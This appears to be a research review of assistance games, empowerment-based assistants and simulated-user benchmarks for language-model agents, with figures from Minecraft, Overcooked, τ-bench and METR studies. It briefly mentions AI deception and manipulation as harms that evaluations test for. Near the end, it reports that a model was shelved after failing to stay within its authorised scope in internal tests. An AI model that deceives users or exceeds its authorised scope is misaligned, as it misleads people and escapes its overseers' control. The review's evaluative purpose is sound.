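A kitchen game like Overcooked-AI could not have tested most of what people now ask AI systems to do. In one week of 2026, Arena's users gave agents 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category but made up only 17.5 percent. Other categories included research, planning, images and documents. One user was building an autopilot for an underwater vehicle. These users chose their own tasks and could explain, complain or change their minds in ordinary language.

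Conversation also makes new kinds of harm possible, such as lying about a flight or encouraging someone to take drugs. Evaluations like *Pressure Reveals Character* can test for dishonesty and manipulation in words. Overcooked-AI tests for neither, because its agents can cause harm only through game actions, such as blocking a corridor or spoiling a soup.

The testbeds' main advantage, a known goal, was also somewhat artificial. Overcooked-AI awards points for soup because its designers chose that rule. Laidlaw and colleagues told each participant which house to build, so they could measure success exactly. Someone who asks a chat assistant for help with a wedding speech has no assigned goal and may discover what they want only after reading a draft. Researchers can give a simulated user a goal, but they can't look up a real user's true θ. The user's own opinion of the result may be the best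 evidence available, especially if researchers ask again after the user has seen its consequences.

The gap between ratings and success existed before chat. BASALT's scores also recorded what judges preferred after watching videos. Those judges saw much more of the agent's work than someone who reads only its final report, but they could still misjudge it. Lang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which evaluators misinterpreted how a simulated robot hand was moving.

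## Can an assistance game be scaled up, and does it beat imitation?

Laidlaw and colleagues showed that an assistance game can have far more possible goals than the early gridworlds did. In a simplified version of Minecraft, their assistant helped real people build houses it had never seen, and participants found it much more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation. But the imitation-trained assistant had very few recordings to learn from, and the researchers did not compare their assistant with one trained by RLHF, the method they hoped to replace. Later attempts to apply assistance games to language models have each used only part of the idea.

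### A house only one player can see

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each space contains one of ten block types, counting air. At each step a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions, because a player who places a block chooses both its position and its type, but only a few are valid at any moment. Laidlaw and colleagues gave both players unlimited blocks, so the assistant couldn't help just by fetching materials.

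The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house they have to build, but the assistant sees only the grid and the person's actions, and the two can't talk. Here θ is the whole blueprint, with about 10^400 possible values. Most of these are presumably meaningless jumbles of blocks, but the actual goals came from an earlier study in which people built any house they liked, so an assistant can learn what houses tend to look like.

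The reward is the reduction in edit distance, d, which is the smallest number of blocks the players would have to place or break to finish the house:

R = d(before, θ) − d(after, θ)

The two terms are reversed in the paper, which would reward players for moving away from the goal. The intended order is clear from the text, where a correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. If the person places a correct block while the assistant breaks another correct one, the distance stays the same and both players get 0.

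### Why the assistant learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build the target house when it was visible, but hardly helped when it was hidden.

The scoring explains much of this. If a block has probability p of being correct, placing it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below one half. An untrained assistant is usually wrong, so early in training it mainly learns that building loses points. The shared reward also makes learning harder, because the assistant receives points for the person's good moves no matter what it has just done.

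The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and giving it extra training in choosing the right type of block. The best PPO assistant still built only 7 percent of the house.

### Predicting the house before choosing a move

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. AlphaZero looks ahead with a tree search, which simulates different sequences of moves. To do this in an assistance game, the search would need to know what the person will do next and how many points each move will earn, and the assistant can see neither. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network with four outputs, called heads:

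- The **policy head** suggests actions for the assistant.
- The **value head** estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The **goal head** gives the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house.
- The **human-action head** predicts the person's next action.

The goal head predicts about 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type in each of the 1,100 spaces, which is more manageable than predicting one for every possible house. Because the players score block by block, these probabilities are enough to calculate the average reward for the next action. The network also keeps a memory of the game so far, so it can revise its prediction for a whole wall after the person has placed a few blocks.

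At each step of the search, the algorithm chooses the assistant action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

h is the history of the game, Q is the average result the search has found so far for action a, and π is the probability of a from the policy head. N(h) counts the actions the search has tried from this point, and N(h, a) counts how often it has tried a. The second term is larger for actions that have a high π and that the search has rarely tried, and c sets the weight of that term.

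The search then draws a likely human action, works out the new state of the grid and uses the goal head to estimate the reward. It continues until it reaches a position it has not examined before, where the value head estimates the remaining reward. After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.

During training the researchers know the real house, so they can correct the goal head directly instead of relying on points. They also trained some PPO assistants to predict the house, but none of these performed well. The extra information alone therefore doesn't seem to explain AssistanceZero's success. Using the predictions to plan probably matters too.

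The goal head tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so the researchers penalised it for moving far from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, removing this penalty cut the share of building done by the assistant from 25 to 18 percent. An assistant without memory contributed nothing to the building.

The main results, with a simulated person and unfamiliar houses, were:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
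|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| First PPO version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person took 21 percent fewer actions and the pair finished more of the house. The assistant did just as well without search, using only its policy head, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during play.

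### Choosing a simulated person

An assistant that suits one simulated person may not suit real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They trained three with behaviour cloning on recordings of 18 games by five people, half played alone and half with an experienced Minecraft player as the assistant. One model learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from all of them. They trained two other models with PPO and AlphaZero only to earn reward.

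The last three used piKL, a method that combines each clone with a tree search. The search looks for moves that earn reward, while the clone steers it towards moves a person would make.

The table compares four of the models with real people. Prediction error is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the action a person took when playing alone. Lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
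|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone of all games | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL with that clone | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | 80% | 95% |

The models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The behavior-cloned model was best at predicting the next action, but its small errors accumulated over a game and it built too slowly. Planning corrected its speed and made its predictions only slightly less accurate, partly because the researchers tuned piKL to balance speed and accuracy.

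They then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The piKL models generally produced the best assistants, and the two reward-seeking models produced the worst. This fits the evidence from Overcooked-AI that training with a perfect player prepares an agent poorly for working with people.

However, piKL plans as though the assistant will do nothing, so unlike the teaching humans in CIRL, it can't work out which block would reveal the design sooner. AssistanceZero learns a response to piKL as a fixed partner, which is a simpler problem than finding the best pair of policies.

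### How strong was the imitation baseline?

For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained two assistants in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model. For the first, they had a clone build 10,000 houses, then trained a network that couldn't see the blueprint to predict the clone's actions. Like a coding tool that completes a programmer's line, this assistant acts only when it can predict the person's next action with fairly high confidence. For the second, they fine-tuned that network on recordings of the experienced player helping people, and tried 540 combinations of settings to find the best version.

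The piKL human model took 245 actions when working alone. With the two assistants, it took 240 and 241, so neither helped much. With AssistanceZero, it took 179, and AssistanceZero built 26 percent of the house.

The result doesn't settle whether assistance games beat imitation, because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine games of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero practiced for about eight million steps with a simulated person. This practice needed no expert assistant, which is an advantage when demonstrations are scarce. But companies that train language models can collect far more than nine demonstrations, and the experiment didn't test imitation with that much data.

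### Sixteen people and five houses each

The study with real people had 16 participants. Laidlaw and colleagues assigned each a different house, which no assistant had seen before. Each participant built the house once for practice, then four more times in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The expert was Micah Carroll, who worked on the first Overcooked-AI study.

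On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. The 90 percent confidence intervals were ±0.3 to ±0.5, so AssistanceZero's lead over the fine-tuned assistant, which was trained by imitation, is clear even in this small group. In one game, AssistanceZero continued a roof the person had started, leaving the person free to work on another part of the house.

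Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). The paper shows the average reduction only in a chart, without giving the number. The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for a reduction and makes significance easier to reach. The evidence that AssistanceZero saves real people work is therefore weaker than the evidence that they found it helpful, and the 21 percent figure from the simulation shouldn't be used in place of the missing number.

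The goal was also fixed from the start, and all the houses came from one collection, so the study didn't test whether the assistant could help someone who wanted to build a bridge.

### Why there was no comparison with RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues give three reasons for leaving out RLHF. RLHF usually treats the assistant as the only agent, but this game has two. Raters of language models compare single replies, so here they would have to compare single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater could hardly tell whether moving left was more useful than moving up. Laidlaw and colleagues also cite evidence that language models fine-tuned on demonstrations alone can perform almost as well as those trained with RLHF.

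These are good reasons not to copy the chat version of RLHF exactly, but they don't rule out preference learning. Christiano and colleagues had raters compare clips instead of single actions, and raters who could see the blueprint might have been able to compare whole minutes of building. Because the study didn't test this, it supports assistance games over a particular kind of imitation but not over preference learning.

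### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training language models in a similar way. The actions would be the person's and the assistant's messages, and the state would be the conversation so far. θ would be a written description of a task, taken from a large collection. One language model would play a person with that task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming tasks, θ would consist of tests, some of which could be hidden from the simulated person.

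As in other assistance games, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions. It would also have less reason to deceive the simulated person, because the judge would have the task description. But a judge who knows the goal may still be unaware of what happened. In the software installation example from Lang and colleagues, a judge who read only the conversation would miss the hidden error as easily as the user did. The programming version is more convincing because a computer can run the tests, although they can miss errors that nobody thought to check for.

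Later work has developed different parts of this proposal. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) deals with the list of goals. After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new goals the person might have and removes those that no longer seem likely. It ranks the rest by comparing two sets of goals at a time, and the agent acts on goals that are likely enough. Nobody has to write the list in advance, which partly answers Carey's worry about a missing goal, but the agent can still only consider goals the model proposes.

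*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a "conversational assistance game" with reward G − C. G measures how well the outcome fits the user's intent, a hidden parameter θ expressed in ordinary language, and C is the cost of the user's and agent's actions. The assistant's internal model of the user differs from the simulator used to test the assistant, much as Carroll and colleagues kept their proxy human out of training.

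*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026) comes closer to the training that Laidlaw and colleagues had in mind. It trained a small language model through multi-turn conversations with simulated users. All the trained versions met more of the requirements on a set of checklists than the original model did. Rewards taken directly from the simulated users worked better than rewards from a separate judge and needed much less computation.

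This differs from the original proposal in two important ways. First, a language model wrote each user's intent, but the user sent it as the opening message, so the goal was not hidden in the same way. Second, the reward came from the simulated user, without the safeguard of a judge who checks the result against the task. The evaluation gave the assistant a written instruction and scored its response against 10 to 12 requirements, so higher scores don't establish that the assistant got better at finding out what somebody had left unsaid.

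All such training depends on how realistic the simulated users are. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that most researchers prompt a language model to play the user. Other researchers fine-tuned an alternative, UserLM, on the users' side of real chats, and it writes more realistic messages. The paper describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects a trained assistant's ability to work with people, a question researchers had already faced in Overcooked in 2019.

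Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, in the repeated games they study, it is computationally intractable to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best joint policies would earn. Their algorithms approach at least that level. The total shortfall from that level grows in proportion to T^(3/4) over T rounds, ignoring smaller factors, so the shortfall per round halves when the players play 16 times as many rounds. The intractability result applies to the hardest games of this kind, and an assistant may do much better where goals have a familiar structure, as houses do.

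### Helping without guessing the goal

Assistants that increase a person's empowerment avoid inferring θ. In *AvE* (2020), Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the results varied, but this method becomes difficult in larger worlds.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead trains networks to estimate the mutual information between the person's current action and later states, which is how much knowing the action helps to predict those states. For someone in a locked room it is zero, because every action leaves them in the room. For someone equally likely to choose each of four doors to different rooms, it is two bits. The method measures the influence of the actions the person tends to take, rather than of all the actions they could take.

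The researchers tested it in Overcooked with a clone of human players. Their scores were:

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Inferring the reward | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in every kitchen. But the method that inferred rewards did no better than random behaviour in Coordination Ring and much worse than random in Cramped Room, so beating it is weak evidence against goal inference in general. The paper proves that greater empowerment guarantees more reward on average if, among other conditions, people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states. Real goals aren't spread evenly. The researchers give the example of a family whose decision to have a child leaves them fewer options for holidays.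 An assistant that only tried to preserve their options might discourage them from having the child.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding assistants. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing something predictable, so the assistant should write that part and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. Their method, Empower, picks a random point in a finished program and finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability (above about 80 percent in the simulations). It then trains the assistant to write exactly that much.

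Empower is still a form of imitation, with a rule for when to stop. A language model, rather than people, wrote the programs it was trained on. In simulations, a language model playing the programmer solved coding problems an average of 192 percent more often with Empower than with ordinary imitation.

Ellis and colleagues gave each correct program a score of 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written) to account for the programmer's effort, where a token is a word or part of one. A failed program scored 0. A programmer who reads 1,000 suggested tokens and writes 200 would score about 0.82, compared with 0.74 for one who writes 600 alone. Empower scored highest on this measure too. The measure is similar to the count of human actions in the building game, but it also includes the work of checking suggestions.

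In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred Empower to an untrained model with a limit on the length of its suggestions (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.1 percent of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the other model's, and deleted less of what they accepted. But Empower made only about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, so participants accepted roughly 17 from it and 21 from the other model. They seem to have liked Empower's less frequent interruptions, which doesn't mean it saved them work. Because the other model was untrained, only the simulations compare Empower with imitation training.

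Acting only when the next step is predictable hardly helped in the Minecraft game, where the first imitation assistant took roughly that approach. Programs may contain longer predictable stretches than houses do. Ellis and colleagues tested only on competition problems, so it is unclear how well the method suits everyday programming.

Empowering one person can take control away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to a set of computer-generated gridworlds in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Helping the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the gridworlds, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. A standard assistance game could have the same problem, because its reward includes only one person's goal.

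## Have interactive evaluations of language models recovered these measurements?

Interactive evaluations have recovered some of these measurements. Newer ones let a model work through a whole conversation or task, then check the result against a goal the designers know, as the older testbeds did. Several also test whether a model asks useful questions or can share control with somebody else. But another language model usually plays the person, and agents often do better with these simulated users than with real people. Few studies measure how much work an assistant saves, and none of the main evaluations scores whether an assistant can infer a goal by watching someone.

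### How a language model plays the user

A user simulator is a language model that plays the user, following a brief the agent can't see. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the brief might describe someone who wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. At each turn, the simulator reads the brief and the conversation so far and writes the customer's next message. The agent then replies or uses a tool, such as one that changes a booking. At the end, a program compares the airline's database with the state it should be in.

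The brief serves the same function as θ in an assistance game. Researchers can run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone, but the simulator, like the proxy human in Overcooked-AI, may not behave as real people do.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models normally receive in one message and split them into pieces. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready, then gives the other facts one at a time. An assistant that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours.

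The simulator, GPT-4o-mini, chose which piece to reveal next and rephrased it to fit the conversation. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 instructions of six kinds, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, and ran each instruction ten times. Splitting the instructions lowered scores by 39 percent on average, even though the models could attempt an answer at every turn and the conversation ended as soon as one was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, fell from 97 to 44 percent on database queries.

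The researchers ran further tests on four of the tasks to find out whether the wording or the timing caused the drop:

| How the model receives the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, original wording | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then a full recap at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
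| One new piece per turn, repeating all earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The wording made little difference. Even a complete recap at the end recovered only about half of the loss, which suggests that the models' own earlier answers made their later ones worse. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it.

They also measured ability and consistency separately. For each instruction, they measured ability as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated runs, and inconsistency as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Across the models, splitting the instructions lowered the 90th-percentile score by 16 percent and more than doubled the gap. The models could often still do the task, but their success depended heavily on how the particular conversation went.

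Newer models still have the problem in a related test. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), users revise their request or switch to a different one partway through. Accuracy fell by up to about 30 percent compared with the single-message version, and GPT 5.1 often used up its limit of 100 tool calls on software tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting models look up documents did not remove the problem, although at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

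In these tests, the user eventually states every requirement. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the goal harder to find by simulating a user who is planning a trip and mentions preferences only indirectly. A user who wants direct flights, for example, might say that they keep a packed schedule and like to spend as little time as possible in transit. The user gives such a hint when the agent asks about the right subject, or after several turns without progress. The agent searches lists of options such as flights and hotels. It scores 1 for choosing the best option, 0.8 for another that satisfies every preference, and 0 for anything else.

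GPT-4o scored highest of the 11 models, averaging 0.33 when it could recommend only one option of each kind. Claude Sonnet 4 drew out the largest share of user preferences, 34 percent, and about a quarter of those came from hints the user volunteered. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

A second version let the models recommend several options and counted only the best. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, even though it drew out only 15 percent of the preferences, down from 27 percent in the single-choice version. A model can therefore do well in the second version by offering a long list instead of learning what the user wants. The single-choice version is a better test of inference, though GPT-4o may have had an advantage in both because it also played the user and generated the travel options.

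### When the user has to press the buttons

In τ-bench, the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for mobile phones, where the customer has to do part of the repair. The agent can look up the account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can check the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. The simulated user has 30 tools for operating a simulated phone, and a program checks at the end whether the phone works.

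Formally, this is a decentralised POMDP, in which two players each see part of the world and share one reward. An assistance game has the same structure, but here the customer says what is wrong in the first message, so the hidden part is mostly the state of the phone and the account.

Barres and colleagues also tested a version with no user, in which the agent controlled both sets of tools. The difference between the two versions shows how much performance the agent loses by working through a user. GPT-4.1 solved 34 percent of the 114 phone tasks with a user, 18 percentage points fewer than without one, and o4-mini lost 25 points. This is one of the cleanest measurements of coordination in the newer evaluations, because the fault and the repair stay the same and only the division of control changes.

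By mid-2026, the leading models had reached about 99 percent on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a public ranking. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 percent and GPT-5.4 at 98.9. Easier tasks don't explain the rise, since *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on model training that used the benchmark, notes that the latest release corrected more than 75 airline and retail tasks but left the phone tasks unchanged. However, testers may use different models to simulate the user. *MAD-OPD* used a Claude model, while Barres and colleagues had used GPT-4.1.

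A model that scores 99 percent can guide this kind of user through this kind of repair. Some of the simulated users had personalities. One was a retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming and interrupts with anxious questions, and the 2025 models tended to do worse with her than with a more confident user. But Barres and colleagues acknowledged that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the gap in understanding between an expert and a novice, which is a large part of real technical support.

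### Working on the same document, program or world

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets both partners act without taking turns. A person and an agent share a workspace, such as a text editor or a data notebook, and either can edit it or send a message at any time. The agent receives a notice when something changes and can choose to wait for its teammate. The tasks are planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data.

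With simulated partners, the agents sometimes ran out of steps before they finished. GPT-4o delivered a travel plan 87 percent of the time when working alone and 75 percent with a partner, but the plans it delivered with a partner were better. In data analysis, it delivered results less often with a partner, and those results were worse.

Real users were more positive. They preferred the work of the best collaborative agents to that of fully autonomous ones 86 percent of the time for travel, 74 percent for data analysis and 66 percent for the research section. But communication failed in 65 percent of cases, and the agent lost track of the situation in 40 percent. The win rates compare a person and an agent with an agent alone, so they show that the person's involvement helped, but not whether the agent helped the person.

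Shao and colleagues also measured how evenly the two partners shared the initiative, using the entropy of their shares. Partners who each make half of the suggestions and decisions score 1, and a 90-to-10 split scores about 0.47. In simulated travel planning, GPT-4o averaged 0.42 and GPT-4-turbo 0.05. An even split isn't always better, since someone may want to hand over a tedious job, but the measure can show when one side does all the directing.

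Other evaluations replace the person with a second agent. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives two coding agents different features to add to the same program. For example, one might change how the program saves images while the other adds a backup to the same step. The agents can message each other, and succeed only if their changes fit together and pass the tests for both features. Across 652 tasks, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs.

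Messages reduced direct clashes between the two agents' changes but did not raise the success rate. The agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partner was doing. Khatua and colleagues think that working with people depends on the same basic abilities as working with other agents. That is plausible, but a person might notice a broken promise and complain, giving the agent a chance to recover.

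In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested longer tasks in ALEM, a survival game they published in June. Teams of agents explore, trade, make tools and fight monsters. Some jobs require several agents to act at once, and others require one agent to finish what another started. The game changes these requirements every time, so agents can't memorise a routine.

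Across 13 models, the average return was about 6 percent of the maximum. The researchers scored coordination separately from ordinary progress, and on the hardest setting the two leading models differed sharply:

| Model | Ordinary progress | Coordination | Coordination without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | not tested |

GPT-5.4 was nearly as good as Gemini at the game itself but much worse at the parts that needed a teammate. A single total score would have hidden this gap, just as average reward hid failures in Overcooked-AI.

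Tessera and colleagues also put three different models in one team, which comes closer to the old question of how well agents work with unfamiliar partners. The mixed team scored within 0.1 points of the average its members earned in single-model teams. This result is hard to interpret because the agents may have worked well with unfamiliar partners, or they may have coordinated so little that changing their teammates hardly mattered.

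### Which questions are worth asking?

*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much a coding assistant's questions help and how many it asks. The researchers used software tasks with missing information and ran test suites to check whether the finished program worked. They trained a model, CLARITI, to ask relevant questions that the user could answer. It reached about the same success rate as GPT-5, 36.8 percent, while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of GPT-5's 5.1.

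They also found that success often levelled off or declined as the number of questions rose, so a test that rewarded models just for asking would encourage the wrong behaviour. Scoring the finished program avoids this problem, as the shared reward does in an assistance game. However, the researchers report the number of questions separately instead of subtracting a penalty for each one.

Stronger models also ask needless questions. *CONTRA* (2026) tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others, and notes that coding agents may ask about things the user has already told them. Its method filters out questions whose answers wouldn't change what the program does. For every agent tested, it gave the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones. *SWE-Clar* (2026) studies an earlier stage, in which an agent questions a simulated client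 before building the software and has to decide when to stop asking.

### How different are simulated users from real ones?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the simulator's place in τ-bench. They compared these people with 31 simulators, using the same 165 tasks and the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. It performed better with most of the general-purpose models acting as simulators than it did with people.

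The transcripts suggest why. A simulated customer tends to open with a full name, email address, order number and date, where a person might just ask for help with a return. This is how GPT-4o compared with people on four measures:

| Share of the user's messages that were | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
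| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues combined such comparisons with differences in task success and users' ratings to produce an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. UserLM, which was trained on the users' side of real chats, scored 62.0. The agent also succeeded less often with UserLM than with people. The researchers attributed this to UserLM's difficulty following a complicated brief, so being able to sound like a user in ordinary chat is evidently not enough to play a customer with a specific problem.

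A second study shows that simulated users can give a roughly accurate average success rate but be far off at particular levels of difficulty. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels were based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded with a simulated user in five attempts, from never to always, so the simulated average was 50 percent. With people in the United States, the same agent averaged 45.2 percent, about five points lower, but the gap at each level of difficulty averaged 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent.

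Part of that gap may be chance, because each level had only three tasks, and a task that fails five times in a row can still succeed on the sixth attempt with the same simulator. A separate test on all 115 shopping tasks doesn't have this problem. Changing only the model that played the user raised the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. A difference that size could easily change the order of two agents on a leaderboard.

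Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, although only 22 participants in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The researchers held the tasks constant and changed the partner, as in Overcooked-AI.

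The mismatch is about 14 points of success at the top of Zhou and colleagues' range, and about 15 points per level of difficulty in the smaller study. Simulated customers are mostly easier partners than real people, which is the opposite of part of the 2019 problem, where the cloned cooks in two of the Overcooked kitchens were worse partners than real people.

Making a simulator more realistic is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the differences they found, some features improved but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They also cite 2025 research by Naous and colleagues, who found that better assistants don't make better simulators, and by Dou and colleagues, whose simulators agreed better with human ratings when given a profile of the user. Giving a simulator tools helps reduce its mistakes. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user made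 mistakes in 16 percent of phone conversations, where it had tools, compared with 40 percent in retail and 47 percent in airline tasks, where it had none. But they counted failures to follow the brief or to sound natural, so a low error rate doesn't show that real customers would act the same way.

The people in Zhou and colleagues' study also disagreed with the automatic scoring. They judged a third of the passing conversations to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6 percent of the failing ones to be successes. Some may have been wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may not know the company's rules. They were also playing a part rather than pursuing a goal of their own. Still, the disagreement is too large to treat a passing score as evidence that the customer was satisfied.

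### Timing people with and without AI

None of these benchmarks measures how the person would have done alone. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on large projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether to allow or forbid AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 percent.

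A benchmark can't detect this because it leaves out the time people spend writing requests, waiting, checking the result and repairing it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a job takes an hour by hand, and an agent gets it right half the time and otherwise the person has to do it by hand. If using and checking the agent takes 20 minutes, the average is 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes, which saves time. If that takes 35 minutes, the average is 65 minutes, which is slower than working by hand, even though the agent's benchmark score is the same.

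The result applies to early-2025 tools and to experts on familiar code, and METR's follow-up shows how hard it is to update. In February 2026, METR reported that returning programmers now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 percent less. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. Many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the sample probably missed some of the work where AI helped most. Finding people who will work without AI also gets harder as the tools become more useful. METR thought the real benefit was likely to be larger than its estimates and decided to change the study's design.

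Such trials are also expensive. METR paid the first group $150 an hour, and the tasks took about two hours each, so the programmers' time alone cost roughly $74,000. Running every τ²-bench task once cost Barres and colleagues about $40.

### What developers publish about their own models

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, include a few of these measurements. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes τ²-bench, which measures success on an assigned goal when a simulated user shares control. The card also reports employees' estimates of how much more productive the model made them. These estimates are weak evidence of effort saved, because the programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed. A controlled comparison of the same people with and without the model would be much stronger evidence.

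Some internal tests check whether a model respects limits on what it may do. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### A verdict on each quantity

These verdicts concern whether anyone now measures the quantity for language models, and not whether the models do well on it.

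| Quantity | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the person's true goal | Recovered for assigned goals | Programs check the final result against a brief the agent can't see, much as the testbeds did. People's own goals remain out of reach. |
| Goals inferred from actions | Still missing | UserBench hides preferences in hints, but the hints are in words. Collaborative Gym lets an agent see its partner's edits without scoring what it infers from them. |
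| Human effort saved | Partly recovered | METR's trials measure it directly, but they are rare and increasingly hard to run. Counting an agent's questions captures only a small part of the user's work. |
| Whether to ask, wait or act | Partly recovered | Coding studies score questions by their effect on the finished program. Collaborative Gym allows waiting but doesn't measure when waiting was the right choice. |
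| Performance with unfamiliar partners | Partly recovered | Zhou and Seshadri's teams changed the user and kept the tasks fixed. Most benchmark scores still come from a single simulator. |
| Adjustment to a partner during the task | Partly recovered | Split and changing instructions test whether a model can revise its work. They don't test whether it learns how a particular person likes to work. |
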